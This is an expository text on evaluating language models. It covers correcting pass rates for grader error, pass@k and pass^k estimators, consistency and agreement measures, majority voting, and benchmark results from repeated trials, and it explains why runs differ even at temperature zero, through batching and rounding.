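In July 2026, Wang and colleagues published PRIME, a test of whether graders can detect flaws in a derivation. It has 2,530 difficult samples based on college-level problems, and current graders frequently fail to detect the flaws. Because Wang and colleagues selected the samples for difficulty, the failure rate on PRIME will overstate how often graders are wrong on an ordinary set of replies. In textbook engineering problems, for example, correct answers from wrong principles seem to be very rare.

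This ability matters in training. Wang and colleagues used graders that did well on PRIME to reward a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for sound derivations as well as correct answers. The model scored 7.3 to 9.1 percentage points higher on three sets of competition problems than it did when rewarded for answers alone. Across graders, accuracy on PRIME accounted for more than 92% of the variation in training results. This is good evidence that PRIME measures a real difference between graders, at least for mathematics.

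### Correcting a pass rate for grader error

Once evaluators know a grader's sensitivity and specificity, they can estimate how far its mistakes distort a pass rate. Let $\pi$ be the true share of sound replies, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity. The grader passes most of the sound replies and, by mistake, some of the others, so the observed pass rate is

$$q = Se\,\pi + (1 - Sp)(1 - \pi)$$

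Solving for the true rate gives

$$\pi = \frac{q + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

With a sensitivity of 95%, a specificity of 80% and an observed pass rate of 70%, this is

$$\pi = \frac{0.70 + 0.80 - 1}{0.95 + 0.80 - 1} = \frac{0.50}{0.75} \approx 0.67$$

In this case the correction is only about 3 points, because the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel out. It is much larger for a weak model:

| True share of sound replies | Observed pass rate |
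|---|---|
| 30% | 42.5% |
| 50% | 57.5% |
| 80% | 80.0% |
| 95% | 91.3% |

The grader scores weak models too high and strong ones slightly too low, so the measured gap between any two models is three-quarters of the true gap. An imperfect grader can therefore make models look more alike than they are.

The formula assumes that verdicts are pass or fail, that the expert labels used to measure the grader are correct, and that the grader makes mistakes at the same rates on the benchmark as on the labelled sample. The last assumption can easily fail if the benchmark has harder problems or longer replies than the sample.

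Comparing models also requires assuming that the grader's error rates are the same for every model. Suppose two models each produce 67% sound replies, but one writes more persuasively, so the grader's specificity is 70% for that model and 90% for the other. Their observed pass rates would be about 73% and 67%, a difference caused entirely by the grader's errors. Measuring the error rates separately for each model avoids this problem but requires many more expert labels.

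Uncertainty about the grader's accuracy also makes the corrected pass rate uncertain. If the 80% specificity came from only 50 unsound replies, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 91%. The corrected pass rate could then be from 61% to 71%, even before allowing for the limited number of benchmark problems. A random sample of a strong model's work contains few unsound replies, so evaluators may have to seek them out or plant errors in correct replies. Planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

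Grader error does much more damage when a reply must pass every criterion. *SWE Atlas* counts a reply as successful only if it meets all of the mandatory criteria, and its questions about software projects have about ten each. If a grader judged each criterion correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, a flawless reply to a question with ten criteria would pass only $0.95^{10} \approx 60\%$ of the time, whereas its score averaged over the criteria would be 95% on average. Real errors probably cluster on a few ambiguous criteria, so the actual pass rate should be higher than 60%.

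The correction is useless for the worst graders, such as the model graders in the EngTrace experiments that accepted nearly every incorrect step. If such a grader had a specificity of 5% and passed 98% of the correct steps, the denominator of the formula would be 0.03, so a change of one percentage point in the observed pass rate would move the corrected rate by 33 points. EngTrace's arithmetic check would be more informative than any verdict from that grader.

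## Measures of consistency across repeated trials

Once a grader has judged every trial, the evaluator has to summarize the verdicts in a few numbers. Several of these summaries are called consistency, reliability or robustness, and they can rank two models in opposite orders.

### One success or nothing but successes

Suppose a model solves problem $i$ with probability $p_i$ on each trial, independently of its other trials. Over $N$ problems, the three basic measures are

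$$\text{average} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i, \qquad \text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big], \qquad \text{pass}^k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i^{\,k}$$

The average is the chance that a single trial succeeds on a randomly chosen problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ trials succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all $k$ do. For $k = 1$, all three are equal.

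Pass@k comes from research on systems that write computer programs. In *SPoC*, Kulal, Pasupat and colleagues (2019) had a system translate pseudocode into programs and reported its "success rate at B", the share of problems it solved within a fixed budget of B attempts. A budget of 100 raised that share from 25.6% to 44.7%. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) credited them with the idea, used the name pass@k and derived the estimator that most researchers now use. Their model, Codex, solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems with one sample per problem and 70.2% with 100.

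Pass@k is useful when there is a way to identify the successful trial. Programmers can run tests to do this, and some engineers can run a simulation. But if a model gives ten different volumes for a reactor and the engineer can't tell which is right, a high pass@10 is of little help.

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced pass^k, the chance that a model completes a task in all k trials, for customer service, where every customer should get the right result. GPT-4o completed about 61% of the retail tasks on average, but its pass^8 was about 25%. If all the tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been $0.61^8$, or about 2%. GPT-4o must therefore have completed some tasks almost every time and others rarely.

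### Estimating pass@k and pass^k from a few trials

In practice, the evaluator does not know $p_i$, only that $c$ out of $n$ trials succeeded. The standard estimators consider every possible way of picking $k$ of those trials:

$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad \widehat{\text{pass}^k} = \frac{\binom{c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}, \qquad k \le n$$

The first fraction is the share of selections that contain only failures, and the second is the share that contain only successes. The evaluator computes these for each problem and averages over problems. Chen and colleagues published the first estimator, and Yao and colleagues gave both.

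Suppose a model finds the correct reactor volume in four of five trials. Of the ten possible selections of three trials, four contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 0.4. All ten contain at least one success, so the estimate of pass@3 is 1.

Putting the observed success rate into the original formulas would give $0.8^3 = 0.512$ and $1 - 0.2^3 = 0.992$. Chen and colleagues proved that their estimator is right on average, whereas this substitution underestimates pass@k. It also overestimates pass^k, and both errors make the model look more consistent than it is. For a model with a true success rate of 0.8 and three trials, the substitution gives an average of 0.949 for pass@3 instead of 0.992, and 0.629 for pass^3 instead of 0.512.

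An estimator that is right on average can still be far off on a single problem. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of an agent that succeeds in eight of ten trials. The estimate of pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, which the paper interprets as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the agent's true success rate is 80%, that chance is $0.8^8$, or 16.8%. With ten trials, the estimate can only be 0% (for seven or fewer successes), 2.2%, 20% or 100%. When $k$ is close to $n$, the estimate is therefore useful only as an average over many problems.

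If $k$ equals $n$, the estimators reduce to counting. With three trials per problem, pass^3 is the share of problems that the model solved every time, and pass@3 is the share that it solved at least once.

The formulas also assume that the trials are interchangeable. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) points out that this requires earlier trials to leave the environment unchanged for later ones. An agent that edits a shared design file on its first trial would violate this assumption. *Beyond Pass@k* (2026) criticizes using the number of test cases for one program as $n$. Evaluators could make the same mistake with rubrics by counting a reply that meets three of four criteria as three successes in four trials.

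Consistency measures also need a rule for missing replies. *CliniCARE-Bench* (2026), a test of medical reasoning, computes its reliability measures only on cases where every attempt produced a gradable verdict. *StructureClaw* (2026), a structural engineering benchmark, counts a missing result as a failure. Counting missing replies as failures seems better for engineering, because excluding them would favor a model that often returns nothing, as GLM-5.3 did on EngTrace.

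### Two models that average 80%

Suppose model A solves every problem with probability 0.8. Model B solves half of the problems every time and each of the others with probability 0.6. Both average 80%. For model B, pass^3 is $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.6^3 = 0.608$ and pass@3 is $0.5 + 0.5 \times (1 - 0.4^3) = 0.968$.

| Trials | Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | pass@3 | 0.992 | 0.968 |
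| 3 | pass^3 | 0.512 | 0.608 |
| 3 | pass^3 divided by pass@3 | 0.516 | 0.628 |
| 10 | pass@10 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 10 | pass^10 | 0.107 | 0.503 |
| 10 | pass^10 divided by pass@10 | 0.107 | 0.503 |

The average doesn't show that model A can fail on any problem while model B fails only on half of them. For a model with an average of 80%, pass^3 (the probability of solving a problem in all three trials) can range from 0.512, when all problems are equally hard for the model, to 0.8, when it always solves four-fifths of them and never solves the others.

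Pass^k falls as $k$ grows because each extra trial is another chance to fail. It levels off at the share of problems that the model always solves, which is zero for model A and one half for model B. Pass^k values for different $k$ are therefore not comparable. Model A's pass^3 of 0.512 is slightly higher than model B's pass^10 of 0.503, even though model B has the higher pass^k at every $k$ above 1.

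*One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) found similar reversals on 507 business tasks with 20 trials each. GPT-6 Astra ranked fifth on average success (58.3%) but second on pass^20 (46.9%). Kimi-K3 had the highest pass@20 (93.9%) but a pass^20 of only 17.6%. These pass^20 figures are plug-in estimates. If they were calculated with the shortcut described above, a task with 19 successes counts as $0.95^{20} = 0.36$ instead of 0, so the share of tasks that each model completed all 20 times is lower than its pass^20 figure.

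### Ratios and their denominators

The ratio in the table is the number of problems solved in every trial divided by the number solved in at least one:

$$R = \frac{N_{\text{all}}}{N_{\text{any}}}$$

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure called "reasoning robustness" for EngDesign. It is the estimated chance that a model solves a problem in all $k$ trials, given that it solves it in at least one, which equals pass^k divided by the chance of at least one success. As $k$ grows, pass^k falls and the chance of at least one success rises, so the ratio falls even faster than pass^k.

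A better model can have a lower ratio of problems solved in every trial to problems solved at least once. Suppose a model always solves 50 of 100 problems and never solves the rest, so its ratio is 1. A new version still always solves those 50 and solves each of the others with probability 0.3. Over three trials, it solves about 51 problems every time and 83 at least once, for a ratio of 0.62. The new version is at least as good on every problem, but its ratio makes it look much less robust. Evaluators should therefore report both counts along with the ratio.

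The robustness measure in *SEATauBench* (2026) uses a different denominator, dividing pass^3 by the average success rate. This ratio is the chance that two more trials will succeed after one has. It is 0.64 for model A and 0.76 for model B. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on data analysis, instead subtracts pass^3 from pass@3. The difference is 0 both for a model that always succeeds and for one that always fails.

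### Agreement among answers, right or wrong

Agreement among final answers needs no reference solution. If $n_a$ of $n$ trials give answer $a$, the chance that two different trials picked at random agree is

$$\sum_a \frac{n_a(n_a-1)}{n(n-1)}$$

If three trials on the reactor problem give 100 L and two give 10 L, agreement is $(3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/(5 \times 4) = 0.4$. For numerical answers, the evaluator also has to decide how close two values must be to count as the same.

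Attempts can agree and still be wrong, so *CliniCARE-Bench* divides the share of cases on which all attempts agree into the share on which they are all correct (pass^k) and the share on which they agree on a wrong verdict. The second share is worth reporting for engineering problems because repeating the calculation would not reveal these errors.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure agreement on success or failure instead. If $\hat p$ is the observed success rate on a task, its outcome consistency is

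$$(2\hat p - 1)^2$$

This measure is 1 if all trials succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. With very many trials, model A would score 0.36 and model B 0.52. With few trials, the measure is too high. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, so a model that succeeds half the time would score 0.2 on average rather than 0. The measure also treats all failures alike, even when the wrong answers differ.

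*Divergent-Convergent Reasoning* (2026) defines "consistency" differently again, as the share of problems on which more than half of the trials are correct. Over three trials, this share is 0.896 for model A and 0.824 for model B. By this measure, model A is now the more consistent one, because its occasional failures rarely make up a majority of the trials on a problem.

### Spread of rubric scores

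For rubric scores, the simplest measure is the standard deviation of a problem's scores over its trials. If $s_{it}$ is the score of trial $t$ on problem $i$ and $\bar s_i$ is the average for that problem, then

$$\text{SD}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{t=1}^{n}(s_{it}-\bar s_i)^2}$$

*SpatiaLab* (2026), a benchmark of spatial reasoning about images, computes both the standard deviation within each problem across runs and the standard deviation of the benchmark's overall average. The second is much smaller, and in the repeated EngTrace runs on 300 problems it was at most 0.008. If trials are independent, that is compatible with a typical standard deviation of 0.14 within a problem. A model would have this value if it solved about one problem in thirteen half the time and got the same result every time on the others.

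Equal totals can also hide inconsistent work. The reactor rubric gives 5 points for the well-mixed method, 2 for the amount reacted and 3 for the volume. Suppose two models each make four trials:

| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | method only: 5 | everything: 10 |
| Trial 2 | amount and volume only: 5 | everything: 10 |
| Trial 3 | method only: 5 | everything: 10 |
| Trial 4 | amount and volume only: 5 | method and amount: 7 |
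| Standard deviation of totals | 0 | 1.5 |
| Agreement on method | 0.33 | 1 |
| Agreement on amount | 0.33 | 1 |
| Agreement on volume | 0.33 | 0.50 |

Model C's totals never change, but it keeps switching between the right type of reactor and the wrong one. Model D's totals vary more, and its only inconsistency is one wrong volume. The agreement figures are calculated with the same formula used for final answers, with "met" and "unmet" as the two possible answers. They are most useful when the evaluator also reports how often each criterion was met, since a model that never uses the right method would still have an agreement of 1 on that criterion.

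*StructureClaw* sorts whole scenarios into three groups: stable success if all three trials pass every required check, stable failure if none do, and unstable otherwise. The same labels would work for single criteria. Model D would be stable on method and amount but unstable on volume, so a developer would know which criterion to investigate.

To apply pass@k and pass^k to graded scores, the evaluator has to decide what counts as a pass. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of visual reasoning, requires a reply to meet every criterion. *Claw-Eval* (2026) sets a threshold of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, so a task counts towards pass^3 only if its lowest score reaches 0.75. A small change in the threshold can reverse the result on a single problem. Model D's fourth trial scores 0.7, so its pass^4 is 0 at a threshold of 0.75 and 1 at a threshold of 0.7. Across all of *Claw-Eval*, small changes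 mattered less. The ranking by pass^3 correlated with the original ranking at 0.89 when the threshold was 0.70, and at 0.74 when it was 0.90.

Another option, worst@k, needs no threshold. *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration* (2025) takes the lowest score among $k$ replies to each problem and averages these minimums over all problems. Over four trials, worst@4 is 5 points for model C and 7 for model D.

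A graded measure can also detect variation that pass rates miss. In *DMAIC-Bench*, GLM-5.3-Flash passed none of the 18 tasks of one type in any of three attempts, so pass@3 and pass^3 were both 0. Its scores on those tasks still had an average spread of 0.202, higher than the 0.166 on a group of 48 tasks that it sometimes passed.

### Regrading a reply and grading new replies

Grading one fixed reply several times measures only the grader's repeatability. Grading several new replies once each measures the variation in the replies and in the grading together. If the two are independent, their variances add up:

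$$\sigma^2_{\text{observed}} = \sigma^2_{\text{replies}} + \sigma^2_{\text{grader}}$$

Suppose the scores of fresh replies to a problem have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. If regrading the same reply gives a standard deviation of 0.5, differences between replies account for a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1.5^2 - 0.5^2} = 1.41$ points. If regrading gives 1.2, they account for only 0.9, and most of the observed variance comes from the grader.

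Grader error can lower pass^k considerably. If a model's replies are all correct and the grader fails 5% of them at random, the measured pass^3 is $0.95^3 = 0.857$. A grader that misses the same error every time can raise pass^k, and would give a perfect score to a model that always mistakes the tank for a pipe.

### Majority voting and why agreement can mislead

Majority voting, which researchers call self-consistency, uses repeated trials to choose an answer. The evaluator runs the model several times and keeps the most common final answer:

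$$\hat a = \arg\max_a\, n_a$$

*Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) tested voting with 40 replies per question. On arithmetic problems, voting was more accurate than a single chain of thought for all four models, and more replies gave better results.

The method relies on the assumption, stated in the textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), that correct reasoning leads to the same answer by different routes, while mistakes lead to different wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the correct answer, 100 L, in three of eight trials. Voting picks 100 L if the other five answers all differ, but 10 L if all five are 10 L. Arithmetic slips probably lead to different wrong answers more often than conceptual errors do, because a model that applies the same wrong equation each time will get the same wrong number.

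*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, September 2026) measured how much wrong answers scatter. The study used 1,171 problems from three mathematics benchmarks and two multiple-choice tests, none devoted to engineering. Eight model configurations answered each problem eight times, for 74,944 replies. Four of the configurations were Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, each with reasoning mode on and off, so Althoubi could compare each model with itself.

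The main measure, the collision index, applies the agreement formula only to wrong answers. If five wrong answers are 10, 10, 10, 50 and 1,000 L, the index is $(3 \times 2)/(5 \times 4) = 0.3$. The index was higher with reasoning on in all ten comparisons (two models on five benchmarks), by a median of 0.133. For Qwen3-32B on MATH-500, it rose from 0.297 to 0.487.

Models make fewer errors with reasoning on, and the problems they still get wrong may be harder. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison on problems where both modes gave at least two wrong answers. The index was still higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons with enough problems, a pattern that is hard to dismiss as chance. The evidence for any single comparison is weak, since four of the original ten confidence intervals include zero. The controlled comparison also covers only two models from one family.

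More concentrated errors should make voting less effective, but this matters on fewer problems when reasoning is on. The share of problems with fewer than half of the replies correct averaged 0.136 with reasoning on and 0.369 with it off. On MATH-500, voting over eight replies closed about a quarter of the gap between single-reply accuracy and 100%, both for the four reasoning configurations and for the four others. Althoubi found that voting corrected 9.8% of the problems that reasoning models mostly got wrong, compared with 14.4% for other models, but the difference was not statistically significant.

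Giving more weight to replies in which the model seemed more confident did not help either. Althoubi tested 280 combinations of weighting method, model and benchmark, and none was significantly better than a plain vote. The weighted and plain votes produced the same answer 98.5% of the time.

The study's title overstates how badly agreement fails as a signal. When Althoubi used agreement to rank the Qwen3 answers, a correct answer had an 81% to 96% chance of ranking above an incorrect one, compared with 50% for guessing. On GPQA-Diamond, a difficult science test, the range over all eight configurations was only 61% to 80%. Agreement can therefore help an engineer decide which answers to check first, but it is weak evidence that any one answer is correct. Althoubi also cites Ding's finding that GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80% of its answers agreed,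 although Ding's study did not record the exact model versions.

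## What repeated trials have found and why runs differ

EngDesign, a 2025 benchmark by Guo and colleagues, provides the most direct evidence on how consistently models do engineering work. Each model attempts every task three times. Other researchers have run up to 100 trials per question, but mostly on science questions, puzzles and office tasks.

### Three attempts at each design

EngDesign has 101 tasks in nine fields, including control systems, structures, robotics and chip design. A typical task might ask for a controller that keeps a stirred tank at a set temperature. Many controllers would work, so there is no single correct answer. The model writes out its reasoning and enters the controller's parameters in predefined fields. A program then simulates the tank with those parameters, measures properties such as settling time and overshoot, and returns a pass or fail, a score out of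 100 and a log.

Simulation suits a study of consistency because the same design should get the same result every time, so nearly all the variation between trials comes from the model. But the simulator evaluates only the design, so the "reasoning robustness" ratio of Guo and colleagues (tasks passed every time divided by tasks passed at least once) measures the consistency of the designs, not of the written reasoning behind them.

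| Model | Average pass rate | Robustness ratio | Passed at least once | Passed every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 34.4% | 0.61 | 40–46% | 24–28% |
| o4-mini-high | 34.0% | 0.57 | 40–48% | 23–27% |
| o1 | 29.2% | 0.62 | 33–39% | 21–24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 17.9% | 0.35 | 23–32% | 8–11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 14.2% | 0.20 | 19–30% | 4–6% |

The last two columns are calculated from the other two. A model that passed a task in some trials but not all must have passed it once or twice, so the ranges run from one pass on every such task to two passes on every such task. DeepSeek-V3 attempted only the tasks without images. The paper's list of settings gives "gemini-1.5-pro" as the identifier for Gemini 2.0 Flash, so that row may describe an older model.

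The other pass rates were 15.7% for GPT-4o, 20.1% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking and 22.6% without it, 25.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 29.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 31.6% for o4-mini at its normal setting and 33.6% for o3 at high effort.

The first three models in the table are reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they reply. They were clearly more dependable than the other two, but the exact ratios mean little. Gemini passed all of its trials on only about four to six tasks, so doing so on two more would have raised its ratio from 0.20 to almost 0.3. Even o3 failed at least once on more than a third of the tasks it could do.

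Averages hid most of this variation. GPT-4o's overall pass rate had a standard deviation of only 0.8 percentage points over the three runs, but its pass rate on the eight operating-system tasks had a standard deviation of 5.9 points, because it passed one of those tasks in one run and none in the other two.

Every model failed all five analog circuit tasks in every trial, and the models in a follow-up experiment still failed such tasks after ten rounds of feedback from the simulator. Feedback helped much more on other tasks. On a subset of 71 tasks, o3 passed almost 60% after ten rounds. Some of that gain probably came from having ten attempts, since o3 passed at least 40% of all tasks within three independent attempts. Ten further attempts without feedback would show how much the feedback itself contributed.

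Guo and colleagues also labelled the failures of three models by hand. Missing domain knowledge and violated constraints made up roughly 55% to 67% of the labels, and calculation errors made up at most 9%. But calculation errors were the most common fault on EngTrace's textbook problems. Repeating a trial can fix an occasional arithmetic error but is unlikely to supply knowledge the model lacks.

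### True or false, five times over

Several of the same researchers had studied consistency a year earlier. *Benchmarking the Capabilities of Large Language Models in Transportation System Engineering* (Syed, Light and colleagues, 2024) introduced TransportBench, a set of 140 undergraduate problems from two courses at the University of Illinois. Human experts read one reply per problem and judged its answer and reasoning. Accuracy ranged from 42.1% for Llama 3 to 67.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

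To measure consistency, the researchers asked each model the 73 true-or-false questions five times and counted the questions that received mixed answers. In a separate test, they asked each model to check its solutions carefully and counted the correct answers it changed to wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy over five trials | Questions with mixed answers | Correct answers changed to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
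| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75.6% | 8.2% | 16 of 53 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 70.9% | 26.0% | 31 of 52 |
| GPT-4o | 65.5% | 23.3% | 6 of 46 |
| GPT-4 | 63.8% | 23.3% | 4 of 43 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.8% | 24.7% | 34 of 44 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 60.5% | 12.3% | 25 of 44 |
| Llama 3 70B | 49.8% | 4.1% | 22 of 33 |

Llama 3 was the most consistent model and the least accurate, because it answered "true" in almost 90% of trials. It lost that consistency when asked to check its answers. It changed 22 right answers to wrong ones and, judging by its final score, 30 wrong answers to right ones, a total of 52 reversals in 73 answers. Claude 3 Opus reversed 60. Both models seem to have treated the request to check as a sign that they were wrong.

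These figures are now mainly of historical interest. The best models score 97% or more on EngTrace's textbook calculations, and programs do much of the grading that experts did for TransportBench. Unlike the mixed-answer rate, EngDesign's ratio does not improve when a model repeats the same mistake.

### Thirty runs, and a hundred

*ReasonBENCH* (Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) compared ten reasoning strategies on one model, GPT-4.1 Nano, and twelve models using one simple prompt. The strategies ranged from asking for an answer directly to searching through many partial solutions. The study ran each combination of model and strategy 30 times on six tasks: arithmetic puzzles, programming, questions that require combining several facts, very hard expert questions, university science problems and writing sonnets.

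The study's best-known figure is that the top strategy beat its nearest rival in only 77% of single-run comparisons. This figure comes from comparing two strategies, ReAct and FoA, on one task, HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts. On the same task, the top model, o4-mini, beat Claude Haiku 4.5 in 88% of comparisons. Researchers who ran each system once could therefore easily publish the wrong ranking. If the two strategies' scores are normally distributed with equal spread, a 77% win rate means their averages differ by about one standard deviation of a single run. Averaging five runs of each would then give the right order about 95% of the time.

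The researchers also split the variation in scores on individual items into its sources. About three-quarters came from differences between tasks, systems and items. Whole runs that went better or worse than usual accounted for only about 1%. The remaining quarter was unexplained in their statistical model and includes cases where a system gets an item right in one run and wrong in the next. This fits GPT-4o's EngDesign results, where changes on single tasks mostly cancelled out in the average.

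In *Prompting Science Report 1*, a Wharton School study, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini 100 times on each of the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond, with random word choice nominally switched off. They counted the questions that each model answered correctly in all 100 attempts, at least 90, or at least 51. With the standard prompt, GPT-4o answered about 18% of the questions correctly in most attempts but not all.

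At the strictest threshold, which requires a correct answer on all 100 attempts, GPT-4o scored about 30%. Meincke and colleagues conclude that neither model did significantly better than random guessing at this threshold, but their comparison is misleading. They used a baseline of 25% because each question has four options. Only a model that guessed once and repeated that guess on every attempt would reach this baseline. A model that guessed afresh each time would practically never get a question right 100 times in a row, so GPT-4o's score is poor but far better than fresh guessing.

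Prompt wording greatly affected the results on some questions. Starting the prompt with "Please answer" instead of "I order you to answer" raised GPT-4o's success rate by 61 percentage points on one question and lowered it by 63 on another. These effects cancelled out over the whole test.

### What *Humanity's First Exam* repeats and what it varies

Current models are much stronger than those in the Wharton study, but they still fail on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark published in November, tested 18 models on 544 simple prompts. In one, the model is given a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in front that have no steam rising from them.

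The benchmark repeats identical prompts to test whether a model answers correctly each time. It also varies the prompts, using families of four similar prompts built from one original. The top five models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single trial. They got all four prompts right in an average of 85.8% of families, with a range of 80.5% to 92.4%.

Like EngTrace's template results, the 85.8% therefore mixes random failures with failures on versions that a model always gets wrong, so it is not the chance of solving the same prompt four times in a row. A model that gets each prompt right independently with probability 0.97 would get all four right with probability $0.97^4 = 0.885$, so the drop from the single-trial score is about as large as independent errors would produce. The top models got at least one prompt right in every family.

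Both figures probably understate how well these models do on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models failed it at least once in four attempts. The most relevant result for engineers who give models drawings to read may be that 73% of wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text and symbols.

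### Two years of agents

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, as agents that could use tools and act over many steps. Each model made five attempts at each of 165 general assistant tasks from GAIA and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench. They set the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choice is, to zero wherever the provider allowed it.

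Accuracy rose considerably over the two years, but overall reliability, which combines consistency, robustness and predictability, rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA. The agents tended to choose similar kinds of action from run to run but in a different order. The change in order may be harmless in a calculation with independent steps, but it makes an agent's work harder to audit.

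Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. *Key Findings*, the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's own summary, attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task. Another possible reason is that the outcome measure counts repeated failure as consistency, so a small model can be rated consistent on a task it always fails.

### Drawing words at random

The most familiar reason for differences between runs is the random draw that picks each token. If the model gives token $i$ a score of $z_i$, the probability of choosing it is

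$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the temperature. Suppose that a model has written "V = 2.00/0.0200 =" and that only two continuations have any real chance, "100" with a score of 5 and "10" with a score of 3. At a temperature of 1, it writes "10" about 12% of the time. At 0.5 it does so about 2% of the time. At zero, the software skips the draw and always takes the token with the highest score, and researchers call this greedy decoding. As *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) notes, the output should then be the same every time, at least in theory.

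Evaluators can't always choose a model's temperature. GPT-5's temperature is fixed, so *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran the model three times to see how much its output varied. The success rate stayed close to 96%, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for 10 of the 43 software requirements.

### Why temperature zero is not enough

Computers round the results of their calculations, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that keeps three significant digits might add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100 + 0.8, which rounds to 101.

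Language models add up many numbers, usually at low precision, so adding them in a different order can slightly change each token's score. This rarely matters when one token is far ahead. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which it changed the reply. In one run, a model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In another run on the same question, "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two replies differed from that word on.

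Researchers have disagreed about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues point to the parallel threads of a graphics processor, which can combine their results in different orders. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* argues that the main cause is batching. A server processes requests from many users together, and the size of the group affects how the software divides up the sums, so the same prompt can produce a different reply when the server is busy. The article mostly rejects the thread explanation because a processor that repeats the same multiplication on the same data gets exactly the same result every time. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) also favors batching as the explanation.

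There is strong experimental evidence that batching makes runs differ. According to *The Unseen Variable*, a summary of the work, Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 replies to one prompt from a large Qwen model at temperature zero and got 80 different texts. After the engineers changed the software so that group size no longer affected the order of the sums, all 1,000 replies were identical. The fix slows the main calculations by about 20% and does not make different types of processor produce the same results, as *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) points out. Ordinary users also still face the problem. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, from November 2026, describes prompts that produce different text when a server processes them alone and in a group.

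Studies differ widely on how much scores change between runs. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five models ten times on eight tasks, using settings meant to remove all randomness. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs.

Yuan and colleagues tested four small open models with greedy decoding under 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and group size. The table shows the standard deviation of accuracy across those combinations at BF16, a common low-precision number format.

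| Model | Type | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 9.15% | 1.04% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Reasoning | 4.60% | 1.59% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Other | 1.71% | 0.83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Other | 1.92% | 0.94% |

The 9.15% is an extreme case. The AIME 2024 competition has only 30 problems, so 9.15% amounts to fewer than three of them. With a more precise number format, FP32, the variation on AIME disappeared and on MATH-500 it fell to 0.23% or less. An evaluator who runs an open model could use FP32, but customers of a commercial service usually can't choose the format.

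The most surprising result is from *ReasonBENCH*, in which Potatmitis and colleagues tested some strategies at several temperatures and found that scores generally varied about as much at temperature zero as at 0.7. This is good evidence that lowering the temperature does not reliably make such systems more consistent, but it does not show how much of the variation comes from the server, because some strategies make random choices of their own. Noisy grading within a strategy also contributes, since results varied less when the researchers gave search strategies a perfect check of their partial solutions to an arithmetic puzzle.

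### How one word changes an answer

Each word a model generates depends on the words it has already written, so a single different word can change the rest of a derivation. On the reactor problem, one run might begin with "The balance gives" and the next with "The conversion is". Both could still reach 100 L, but through different calculations with different chances of error.

Longer replies have more chances to diverge. If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of changing between two runs, a reply of 300 tokens differs somewhere about 26% of the time and a reply of 3,000 tokens about 95% of the time. In practice, the chance varies from token to token. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured token probabilities on several types of processor and found that rounding hardly affected those near 0 or 1, but significantly affected those between 0.2 and 0.8. The effect was similar across models,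 so differences in consistency between them probably depend more on how often their token probabilities fall in that middle range, and on how long their replies are, than on how sensitive they are to rounding.

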